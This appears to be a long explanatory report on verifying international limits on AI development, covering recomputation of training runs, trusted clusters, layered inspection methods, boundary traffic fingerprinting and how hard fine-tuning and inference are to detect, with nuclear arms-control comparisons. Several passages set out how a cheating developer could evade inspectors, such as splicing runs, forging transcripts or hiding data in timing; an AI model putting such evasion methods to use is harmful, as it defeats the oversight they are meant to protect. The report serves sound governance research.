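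Random checks are also likely to miss a small number of false segments. A developer could join pieces of different training runs and declare them as a single run. Only the segments at the joins would fail a check, and 30 checks among 1,000 segments would have a 3% chance of finding a single join. Baker and colleagues suggest also testing every segment in ways that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

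A forged transcript is harder to deal with because the developer knows what it really did and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the original run. Researchers had already fooled proof-of-learning, an earlier version of the method meant to show who had trained a model. Shavit suggests making developers start from random weights that inspectors can check and commit to their data and settings before training begins. It is not clear how developers could commit to their data in advance for reinforcement learning, where a model generates some of its own training data by attempting tasks. Shavit leaves open how to design a protocol that is both efficient and hard to forge.

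The scheme also would not cover every chip. AI chips can run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit found no straightforward way for a chip to detect when it should record a snapshot. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips, so inspectors could rule out violations only on the chips that the owner let them monitor.

Staffing looks more manageable. Shavit assumed a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or about 1.5 times the computing capacity that Epoch AI now estimates. For a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The calculation covers only runs that use at least twice the permitted compute, because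 a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit is not evidence of a violation. Inspectors could cover smaller violations by halving the limit they use in the calculation.

### Checking secrets without seeing them

Inspectors need somewhere to repeat the training without learning the developer's secrets. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside network connection. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply the chips and guard them against tampering. The developer controls the room, supervises the operators and ensures that only an agreed amount of information gets out, which could be as little as a yes or a no.

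Nuclear weapons scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. Inspectors may want to confirm that a container sent for dismantling holds a real warhead, but the warhead's radiation can reveal its design. Managed access is not enough because the measurement itself is secret. An information barrier puts the detector and its computer in a sealed system that shows only a green or red light. Some systems test for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, while others compare the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

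This research produced working devices. In August 2000, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, used a real plutonium weapon component to demonstrate one to a Russian delegation. Britain later developed another with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method that never records the secret. The host loads the detectors in advance with the negative of a genuine warhead's radiation image. If the inspected object matches that warhead, the two images cancel out and leave a uniform result. Two years later, Philippe and colleagues showed that the principle worked on small blocks of steel and aluminium.

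No arms control treaty has yet used an information barrier to authenticate warheads. One persistent difficulty is that neither side wants to trust a device the other could have altered. The host worries that the device contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector worries that it will authenticate any object, whether or not it is a warhead.

A trusted cluster has the same problem, but its equipment is much more complicated. An information barrier can use a simple processor, while a cluster for repeating frontier training might need hundreds or thousands of advanced chips. Hashes do give AI inspectors one advantage, because they make it easy to confirm that the files in the cluster are the ones the developer declared. Nuclear inspectors who compare warheads must first find one they know is real.

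A yes-or-no answer also limits how far inspectors can investigate something unexpected. Baker and colleagues consider letting human auditors see intermediate results and design new tests as they go, which would expose more information to them. They cite a suggestion by Harack and colleagues (2025) that volunteers could do this work in physical isolation. AI systems, whose memory could be erased afterwards, might eventually replace the human auditors, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

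### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues looked for ways to verify an agreement even if one method failed. They describe six layers of verification, any one of which could in principle be enough if states fully implemented it. The table shows how each layer would help inspectors learn what known chips are doing.

| Layer | What it checks | What it must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
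| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and models that each chip used | The chip's design, manufacture and resistance to tampering | Features exist, but are probably possible to hack |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | The taps, and that no data bypasses them | The strongest versions need new hardware, and the analysis is unsolved |
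| Analog sensors, with recomputation | Whether declared work explains the chips' power use and running time | The sensors, the trusted cluster and estimates of chip efficiency | Sensors could be simple, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know about violations | That someone involved is willing and able to report | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts are consistent | That a group cannot lie convincingly | Could start with little preparation |
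| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, intercepted signals and hacking | The agencies' sources, and their honesty with other parties | Already in use |

The on-chip layer would give the most detailed view. Secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software, could ensure that every chip signs a record of its work. However, the chips' owner has unlimited time to attack them, and security features in commercial chips have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. In an agreement between the United States and China, at least one side would also have to rely on chips whose designer or manufacturer it did not trust. Fixing a hardware flaw might mean replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

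Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them for security instead of speed and attach them to chips already in use. One such device, a network tap, copies some of the data that passes between chips or servers. Connections between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and connections between individual chips are about ten times faster. A tap would therefore have to store a sample or analyse the data as it passed. Nobody has yet worked out how to use such data to establish that a cluster ran only the declared program.

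Inspectors would use analog sensors, which measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals, to estimate how much work the chips had done. They would then subtract the work that recomputation had confirmed, and anything left over might be undeclared. Power use is hard to convert into useful work because chips may achieve anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of their peak speed, depending on the task and how well the program is written. A developer could also hide undeclared work by declaring a deliberately wasteful program or claiming to have run the same work several times.

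Inspectors could account for most of a data center's computing and still miss a serious violation. If they could account for 95% of the work done by 100,000 H100s, the other 5% would equal the output of 5,000 chips. In 90 days, those chips could complete about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than some proposed treaties would allow. Baker and colleagues accept that these sensors suit agreements where it doesn't matter much if a small fraction of computing goes undeclared.

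The other three layers depend on how many people would have to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Under a formal whistleblower programme, employees could privately read parts of their employer's declaration and meet inspectors regularly, so that asking for a meeting would not identify anyone as an informant. A government could respond by giving the prohibited work to a small, closely watched team, which may become more practical as AI systems do more of the engineering.

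The six layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" may offer less protection than six separate chances of detection, because layers of the same kind could fail together. A state that can sabotage chips may also be able to sabotage taps and sensors, and both need trusted hardware to analyse their results. An employee too frightened to approach an inspector will probably also lie in an interview. Independence is more plausible between a technical layer and a human one, since people who tamper with chips might later talk about it.

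The study appeared as a working paper without formal peer review. It outlined a plausible answer to every way of cheating it identified, but warned that cheaters could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Recording what leaves the building

Inspectors could also focus on a data center's boundary, where there are far fewer connections than between the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al.) considers a data center that both sides have verified, with a "digital perimeter" that commits the operator to a fixed record of the cluster's traffic.

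*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that could create such a record. All traffic between the data center and the outside world would pass through the device, which would hash the contents and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The developer would keep the original data. Inspectors could later choose some hashes and require the developer to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would repeat the declared computation. By the same formula, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that had misreported 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there was.

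A developer might try to smuggle information past the device by hiding it in the timing of messages or in their technical labels. The device would therefore adjust the timing and replace labels the developer could otherwise choose freely. Some replacements have to be random, so the two sides would generate the random numbers together.

The design also does not need a processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any computation, would let each side watch the other's equipment. The developer, for example, could see every hash sent to the inspectors and confirm that nothing else went with it.

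Recording the data that crosses the building's boundary would make it harder to get the results of a secret training run out, though it would not prevent the run itself. The method works only if inspectors also watch the building closely enough to stop someone from carrying out a drive or adding a cable. A developer might also hide some data in ordinary traffic, because repeated AI computations may not give exactly the same output. If it could hide 1 megabyte a second, it could remove a 1-terabyte model in less than 12 days and a one-page research result in a fraction of a second.

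### What exists so far

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. On-site inspection and rough power monitoring are deployable now. Chip registries and software that checks a chip's location need engineering but no fundamental research. Proof of training, tamper-resistant counting of a chip's operations and secure records of its workload require research and development. The speculative category includes chips that would not start a large training run until several governments had signed their approval.

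These ratings are one researcher's interpretation of published work. They measure whether a mechanism can be built, not how much inspectors would learn from it. For example, inspectors can visit a data center today, but they could not learn from the visit alone what its chips are computing. The methods that would matter most for verifying a treaty are the least developed, and the most mature ones are mainly for monitoring or administrative controls.

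Several parts of a verification system have worked in limited tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a pilot with the developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, that used security features in existing hardware to run confidential safety evaluations. There is also an open-source tool that produces a limited form of signed workload record. These examples show that the basic operations are possible when the parties cooperate, but not that the hardware would withstand a government trying to break it.

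Software can also distinguish AI training from other work. In one test that Ansari cites, classifiers using measurements such as power and network traffic were right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. The classifiers also identify only the kind of work, so they could not tell a permitted training run from a prohibited one.

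The evidence for recomputation comes from small models. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested ways to detect forged training transcripts, using models such as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. One test relies on models memorizing their most recent training data unusually well. If a checkpoint shows no such memorization of the data the developer claims to have just used, the transcript is probably false. Baker and colleagues say these methods have had limited experimental testing, and warn that someone may still invent a forgery that passes.

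Shavit's complete scheme exists only as a design, as do taps on the connections between chips and full accounting with analog sensors. No public test has verified all of a frontier data center's work while the operator tried to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to spread widely enough. The boundary device may be quicker, because operators could add it to existing data centers. Cankaya and colleagues had not built one when they published the design in June 2026, but they expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

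## Why are fine-tuning and inference so much harder to see?

Research on AI verification has concentrated on large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for months. Someone who already has a trained model needs far less computing power to fine-tune or run it. Several developers now publish the weights of models with more than a trillion parameters, and anyone can download these open-weight models.

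The smallest detectable site uses about 10 megawatts, has about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The power estimates below are based on 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, with a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, equal to 2.25 H100s.

### Changing an existing model

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) from the information company Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London published unusually detailed figures for retraining a large model. They started with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion parameters, and improved it for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final training took three weeks, used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost less than $450,000. It never used more than 256 B200s at once, which would draw about 0.6 megawatts, or 6% of the detection floor. The whole project cost about $40 million, mostly for research and infrastructure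 that the company can reuse.

In the team's own tests, the model's average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, close to the 79.5 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. However, its coding score fell.

This job used more than four times the 10^23 FLOP that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow for further training of an existing model. A cheater could reach that limit in about six months with only sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored.

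Changing a model's behaviour can take even less compute. The same team made a version of Qwen3.5-397B with different values in a total of 210 chip-hours. The main step used 64 B200s for about three hours. The model's score for political neutrality rose from 51.5% to 85.3%, but its score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9% to 78.8%. The team was not trying to make the model less safe, and someone who was could probably do so with similarly little compute.

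Smaller models need only one chip. *LazyTrain* (2026) reports fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on a single H800, a version of the H100, by also using the computer's ordinary memory and storage. It includes experiments on an RTX 3090, a gaming card that a chip ledger would probably exempt. The paper acknowledges that lowering the hardware barrier also makes it easier to train models for harmful uses.

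A rule could cover any change that makes a model more capable, however much compute it uses. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for such changes without setting a FLOP threshold. This would cover all of these jobs in principle, but verifiers could check a job's licence only if they knew the job had happened.

### Learning from another model's output

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on the output of a stronger one. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

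Developers rarely publish what distillation costs in compute, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That makes 130 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of tokens times the number of parameters that the model uses for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. Training a model like that on all the exchanges would take

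6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 1.3 × 10^11 ≈ 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP

Twelve H100s could finish the training in 90 days. The real figure would depend on how long the exchanges were and how often the developer reused them, but even 100 times as much training would stay below the detection floor.

Distilling a closed model leaves a trace because the requests pass through its owner's service. But if a developer runs an open-weight model on its own chips, no outside company sees the requests. Chen and colleagues point out that distillation requires a stronger model to learn from and typically can't surpass that model. Small-scale fine-tuning doesn't have this limit. So distillation can spread a dangerous capability to new owners, but it is a poor way to create one that no existing model has.

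### Running a model

Running a model efficiently requires enough chip memory to hold its weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes. The chip maker AMD ran it on eight of its MI355X chips. Older chips have less memory, and the cloud company Spheron says the model needs at least 32 H100s. The instructions for DeepSeek V4 Pro in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* use eight chips. Eight B200s draw about 18 kilowatts and 32 H100s draw about 32 kilowatts, or 0.2% to 0.3% of the detection floor.

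A commercial service needs more equipment. Northflank, another cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips for running Kimi K3 in production. Such a group, drawing about 0.15 megawatts, would still be far too small for satellites to find.

One server with eight B200 chips could keep 50 to 80 AI agents working around the clock. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* puts the cost at $0.30 per million tokens when each user receives 50 tokens a second. If a B200 costs $3 to $5 an hour, that price implies about 2,800 to 4,600 tokens a second per chip. The test used requests with roughly 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so each chip could supply 6 to 10 continuous streams of text, one for each agent. At the same price, generating the 130 billion tokens in the distillation example would cost about $39,000.

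Such an installation would also escape most of the methods for monitoring declared chips. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers and interviews would be unreliable because so few people need to take part. They think power sensors would be unreliable too, because the work's power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error. They add that it isn't clear a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous.

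### Copies and cultures

Kimi K3's weights fit on a single 2-terabyte drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer them in about 21 minutes. Material accountancy works because plutonium that arrives in one place must be missing from another. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors can't use an inventory to work out how many copies exist or where they are. Even if they watch an owner erase ten drives, the owner may have kept a copy on another.

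The closest comparison to a model in arms control is a biological culture, since a thief needs only a tiny amount and the owner's records can still look in order afterwards. In some ways a model is even harder to control. A culture can mutate or die, and someone has to carry it physically, whereas a digital copy is exact, needs no refrigeration and can travel over a network. Inspectors with access to a copy can identify it by its hash, but changing one weight changes the hash.

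The comparison between copying a model and growing bacteria fails when the copies have to do something, because each running copy needs chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. A thousand stored copies can do no more than one. Bacteria multiply by feeding on ordinary nutrients, and they are themselves the weapon. A contagious disease can also spread after an attacker releases it, whereas a model stops working when its chips lose power.

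AI chips are therefore more like the growth medium that UN inspectors traced in Iraq, except that they have an enormous civilian market. In a world with chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, inspectors might be able to trace a missing million, but they would find it very hard to notice that the 32 needed to run Kimi K3 were missing.

States could try to keep a model from spreading. Baker and colleagues suggest that devices on or between chips might one day show that a model's weights stay encrypted and that only other monitored chips can decrypt them. This could protect a model that its developer has kept secret, but no inspector can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls AI systems "trivially copyable" and expects small ones that run on consumer hardware to be especially hard to detect.

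For inference, the nearest equivalent of a significant quantity is therefore the number of copies of a model that someone can run at once. How many are stored matters little, as long as there is at least one.

### Capability that comes from use

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's capability depends mainly on its training. Reasoning models weaken this assumption. Developers train them to write out many intermediate steps before answering, so they can solve harder problems by producing more text, which uses more computing power per answer.

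A user can also run the model several times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With 30 attempts it is about 96%. The user must be able to recognise the right answer, which is easier for software that must pass a test than for a legal argument. Chen and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and found that the best score rose with the number of answers, although the weights stayed the same.

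Even when training is limited, a model's owners can get more out of it by using more compute for each answer. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that developers would need roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate is based on limited data and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

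Whatever the exact ratio, the extra cost matters less for secret work than for a public service. A company could hardly afford to spend 100 times as much on every customer's question, but a government with a few important questions could run one server for weeks to answer them.

Recent models also show that a more capable model can take less compute to train. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all its progress came from later training. A rule that counted only the initial training of a new base model would have missed that progress. Counting all later training as well would fix this, but would still leave out the compute used for inference.

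### Reinforcement learning has grown

The later training that SemiAnalysis describes is mostly reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This training was once a small final step in development. In *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a much smaller model, all the training after the initial stages took 0.6% of the total compute.

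For some developers, further training of an existing model now takes most of the compute. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *介绍 Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach for the previous version, with continued training on data followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

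Additional training at this scale approaches the detection floor. If the original model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the additional training would take 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to occupy 9,100 H100s for 90 days and draw about 9 megawatts. Cursor is also training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. It plans to use ten times as much compute in total and is using Colossus 2, which it says has a capacity of a million H100-equivalents, or 100 times the detection floor.

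Reinforcement learning can also need more chips than its FLOP total suggests, because chips spend much of the time generating attempts, which tends to use them less efficiently than ordinary training. The *EngGPT2* developers achieved well below 10% of peak speed after the initial training. A 90-day job of 10^25 FLOP would need 3,200 H100s at 40% of peak speed, but about 13,000 at 10%, enough to put it above the detection floor. Chen and colleagues estimated 35% and 56% for their two stages of reinforcement learning, so good engineering can remove most of this inefficiency.

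A cheater could also spread the work over many small sites. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), this is easier for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning than for initial training. One reason is that the chips generating attempts can work without waiting for every update. In Chen and colleagues' system, they could use weights up to five versions old. Slow connections would still be a constraint, since downloading all of Kimi K3's weights at 100 megabits a second would take about 35 hours.

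Growth in reinforcement learning makes large projects easier to find but no easier to identify as training, because much of the work consists of running the model, which resembles ordinary inference. Cursor combines the two by using customers' interactions with its Composer model as the reward signal and releasing improved versions to them several times a day. If a treaty limited training but allowed inference, inspectors at such a company would have to check whether the weights were changing, because the same customer requests are used for both.

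### How much inference fits below the floor?

The best reason to expect inference to leave visible traces is that popular services need many chips. A site at the detection floor could hold about 4,400 B200s. At the speeds implied by SemiAnalysis's price, those chips could supply 27,000 to 45,000 continuous streams from DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each user asked ten questions a day and received 1,000-token answers, the site could serve 12 to 19 million people, provided demand was even throughout the day. A service with 500 million such users would need about 260 to 430 megawatts, and more to handle busy hours.

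A service of that size is public anyway. Baker and colleagues point out that checking public products would miss private uses, such as disinformation campaigns and cyberattacks. An observer would have to find the data center to detect those.

Research agents are harder to detect than a mass-market service. A million agents, each producing text continuously at the same speed, would need roughly 220 to 370 megawatts, which no government could easily hide. But by the same calculation, tens of thousands of agents would stay below the detection floor. Larger models and longer documents would reduce the number of agents that could run undetected, while faster chips and more efficient models would increase it.

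The table combines these estimates with Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of what a site of each size looks like. The training examples assume at most 90 days of work.

| Site size in H100-equivalents | Power | What it could do | What an outside observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Up to 0.1 MW | Fine-tune a mid-sized model, distil a larger one, or run a private copy of Kimi K3 | Nothing distinctive; the equipment fits in a 12-metre container |
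| 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 1 MW | Retrain a 397-billion-parameter model in three weeks, or run a few thousand agents | Cooling like that of a hotel or supermarket |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 MW | Run tens of thousands of agents, or carry out reinforcement learning of about 10^25 FLOP | Possibly a data center, if a tip or record points to the right building |
| Above 10,000 | Above 10 MW | Serve hundreds of millions of people, run a million agents, or train at the frontier | Usually a recognisable data center, but not what it is computing |

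A developer can do the same fine-tuning job with a tenth of the chips by taking ten times as long, but a public service needs enough chips to answer its customers quickly. States could therefore check a limit on mass deployment from outside more easily than a ban on possessing a model, modifying it or using it privately.

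## Are algorithmic advances comparable to nuclear weapon design information?

Fine-tuning and inference need chips and a copy of a model, but algorithmic research may produce only an idea and a few lines of code. The nearest equivalent in nuclear arms control is information about how to design a bomb. Governments have guarded that information since the 1940s but have seldom tried to verify that other countries are not working on bomb designs.

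### Secret from the moment of creation

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design and production of nuclear weapons. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but information in this category is classified as soon as it exists, whoever thought of it and wherever they were. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret" or "born classified". Under it, discussing conclusions drawn entirely from public sources can in principle be a crime.

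The best-known test of the doctrine came in 1979, when the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the activist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from public material. The Department of Energy sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily banned publication, but the government failed to stop the article.

The lawsuit also spread the information it was meant to keep secret. In *Knowing Machines*, a book of essays on technology, MacKenzie points out that the suit drew attention to Morland's guesses and in effect confirmed some of them. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a mistakenly declassified 1956 report on weapons development on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. By the late 1980s, a coffee-table book discussed hydrogen bomb design in detail.

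### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how much protection secrecy gave. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists stood in for the "Nth country", the next state to seek the bomb.

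National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, describes its rules. The physicists had to avoid all classified information and could communicate only in writing with the committee that supervised them, so that no expert could give away an answer through a facial expression. They still needed security clearances, because under American law anything they designed would be classified as soon as they created it.

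Dobson and Pipkorn chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. They knew a uranium bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima would have been quicker to design, but found implosion more interesting. Two Livermore scientists who reviewed the work said that a real government might prefer quick results.

By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, the team had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a lorry. According to Dobson, a senior weapons designer told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as big as Hiroshima's.

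It is less certain that the bomb would have worked as intended. The Nuclear Museum reports that the reviewers used computer programs unavailable to the young physicists and got some different results. Censors removed so much of the review that outsiders can't tell how serious the differences were. The historian Alex Wellerstein also expresses doubts in *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967* (2012), and adds that a paper design is a very small part of making a bomb. The participants were also stronger than typical physicists, since the laboratory placed them in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

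The project's cost estimates show that the main obstacle was producing plutonium. To make 50 kg, the imaginary country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium. These would cost about $60 million to build in 1960s money, and running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. Two or three people could produce the design, but the country could not build a weapon from it without these facilities.

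The American government still keeps the design secret. The records released in 2025 even omit the list of public books and articles that the physicists used, presumably because knowing which ones matter would save another designer time.

### Skill that nobody has written down

The Nth Country Experiment suggests that secrecy offers little protection against capable physicists. In the book's chapter on nuclear weapons, MacKenzie and the sociologist Graham Spinardi argue that, besides secrecy and scarce material, the need for tacit knowledge has slowed the spread of the bomb. People can acquire tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, only through practice or by working with someone who has it, whereas they can put explicit knowledge into words, diagrams or computer files.

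Their first example is the design of the first atomic bombs. In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner said that once there was enough plutonium, the rest would be easy. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the staff's work was on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting them off at almost exactly the same moment.

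MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but said that these left out important physics. They were pleased if a test came within 25% of the predicted explosive power. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design but gave up.

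The Soviet bomb project is a more direct test. In 1945, Soviet scientists received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and decided to copy it. They still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. But the delay cannot be attributed to missing tacit knowledge alone, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war.

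Livermore's early history avoids that difficulty because its scientists had access to Los Alamos's documents and American fissile material. Their first two bombs, tested in 1953, fizzled, and the first left its test tower standing. However, Livermore had deliberately tried an unfamiliar design. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, and MacKenzie acknowledges that this is evidence against a strong version of the argument. The designers he interviewed also had a reason to stress their own judgment, because many opposed a ban on nuclear testing.

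*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their work, accepts that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. The record better supports the more modest conclusion of Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme but will make it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failures. That gives other governments time to notice and respond.

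Skills can also become easier to acquire. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that anyone can buy.

### Checking for weapons work without material

Safeguards under the NPT track nuclear material, not knowledge. A physicist who simulates an implosion on a computer uses no nuclear material, so the work would not show up in the state's material accounts. Under the Additional Protocol, states declare research on producing and processing nuclear fuel, but not research on bomb design.

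The 2015 deal with Iran went further by banning activities that could contribute to the design of a nuclear explosive device, even if they involve no uranium or plutonium. The ban is in Section T of *Annex I*, which contains the deal's technical commitments and is published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. It includes "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices" and work on systems that detonate explosives at many points at once, which an implosion bomb needs. The annex's first specific commitment, by contrast, is to redesign and rebuild a reactor, which inspectors can visit.

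The parties never agreed on how to verify this. Section T, unlike many other parts of the deal, does not mention the IAEA. In September 2017, the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, asked the parties to clarify which technology the section covered and what inspectors could do about it (Murphy, 2017, *IAEA Chief Calls for Clarity on Disputed Section of Iran Nuclear Deal*). Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that the section dealt with matters outside the agency's competence (Iran News Daily, *IAEA Has No Authority over JCPOA's Section T*).

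Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, defended the arrangement. He pointed out that other passages of the deal required the IAEA to verify all of Iran's nuclear commitments, and that the agency had reported it was doing so. By his account, the IAEA believed that the Additional Protocol authorized it to do 90% to 95% of its work under Section T. For the rest, it could use the deal's procedure for demanding access. These percentages measure how much of the work inspectors had the authority to do, not how likely they were to catch a violation.

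IAEA specialists wanted Iran to declare its past weapons-related work as a baseline. They also wanted the parties to specify exactly which equipment was suspicious. Blanc doubted that either would help much. He expected an Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and considered intelligence more reliable. A precise equipment list might in effect permit Iran to use anything just below the limits. Without one, inspectors have to judge each case by its context, because oil exploration laboratories also use multi-point detonation systems.

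Simulations are much easier to hide than detonation systems, which are physical objects that inspectors can find. In *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, the Institute for Science and International Security later said that Iran had probably broken the ban on modelling, and that such work is easy to disguise with cover stories that outsiders struggle to assess.

The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran ended the extra monitoring in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. There is therefore no public case of inspectors using Section T to catch or clear anyone. Section T shows that states can agree to ban design work, but it provides almost no evidence about whether inspectors can verify such a ban.

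### How much computing does a new idea need?

Algorithmic research would be easier to verify if it needed a lot of computing power, because inspectors could then monitor the chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the first systematic attempt to find out how much computing power this research needs.

He started from two open-weight models whose developers had published unusually full accounts of their training, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 innovations that the developers had used in initial training, drawing on these accounts and those of the models' predecessors. He then read the paper that introduced each innovation, added up the operations needed to train every model in its experiments, and noted the total speed of the chips. The table gives five examples. The last column shows how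 long eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take to repeat the experiments.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations (FLOP) | Chips used, in H100-equivalents | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic structure of most language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Cuts the data a chip has to move | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 | 2 days |
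| Grouped query attention (2023) | Makes models faster to run | 2 × 10^21 | 2.2 | 1 week |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Reduces the memory a running model needs | 1.6 × 10^23 | Not reported | 1.5 years |
| PTD-P (2021) | Divides training among thousands of chips | Negligible | 480 | Needs many chips at once |

Barnett found that about half of the innovations could have appeared even if no researcher had been allowed more than eight H100s. Capping operations at the number used to train the 2019 model GPT-2 would also have allowed about half. Eight H100s draw about 8 kilowatts and are half the size of the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

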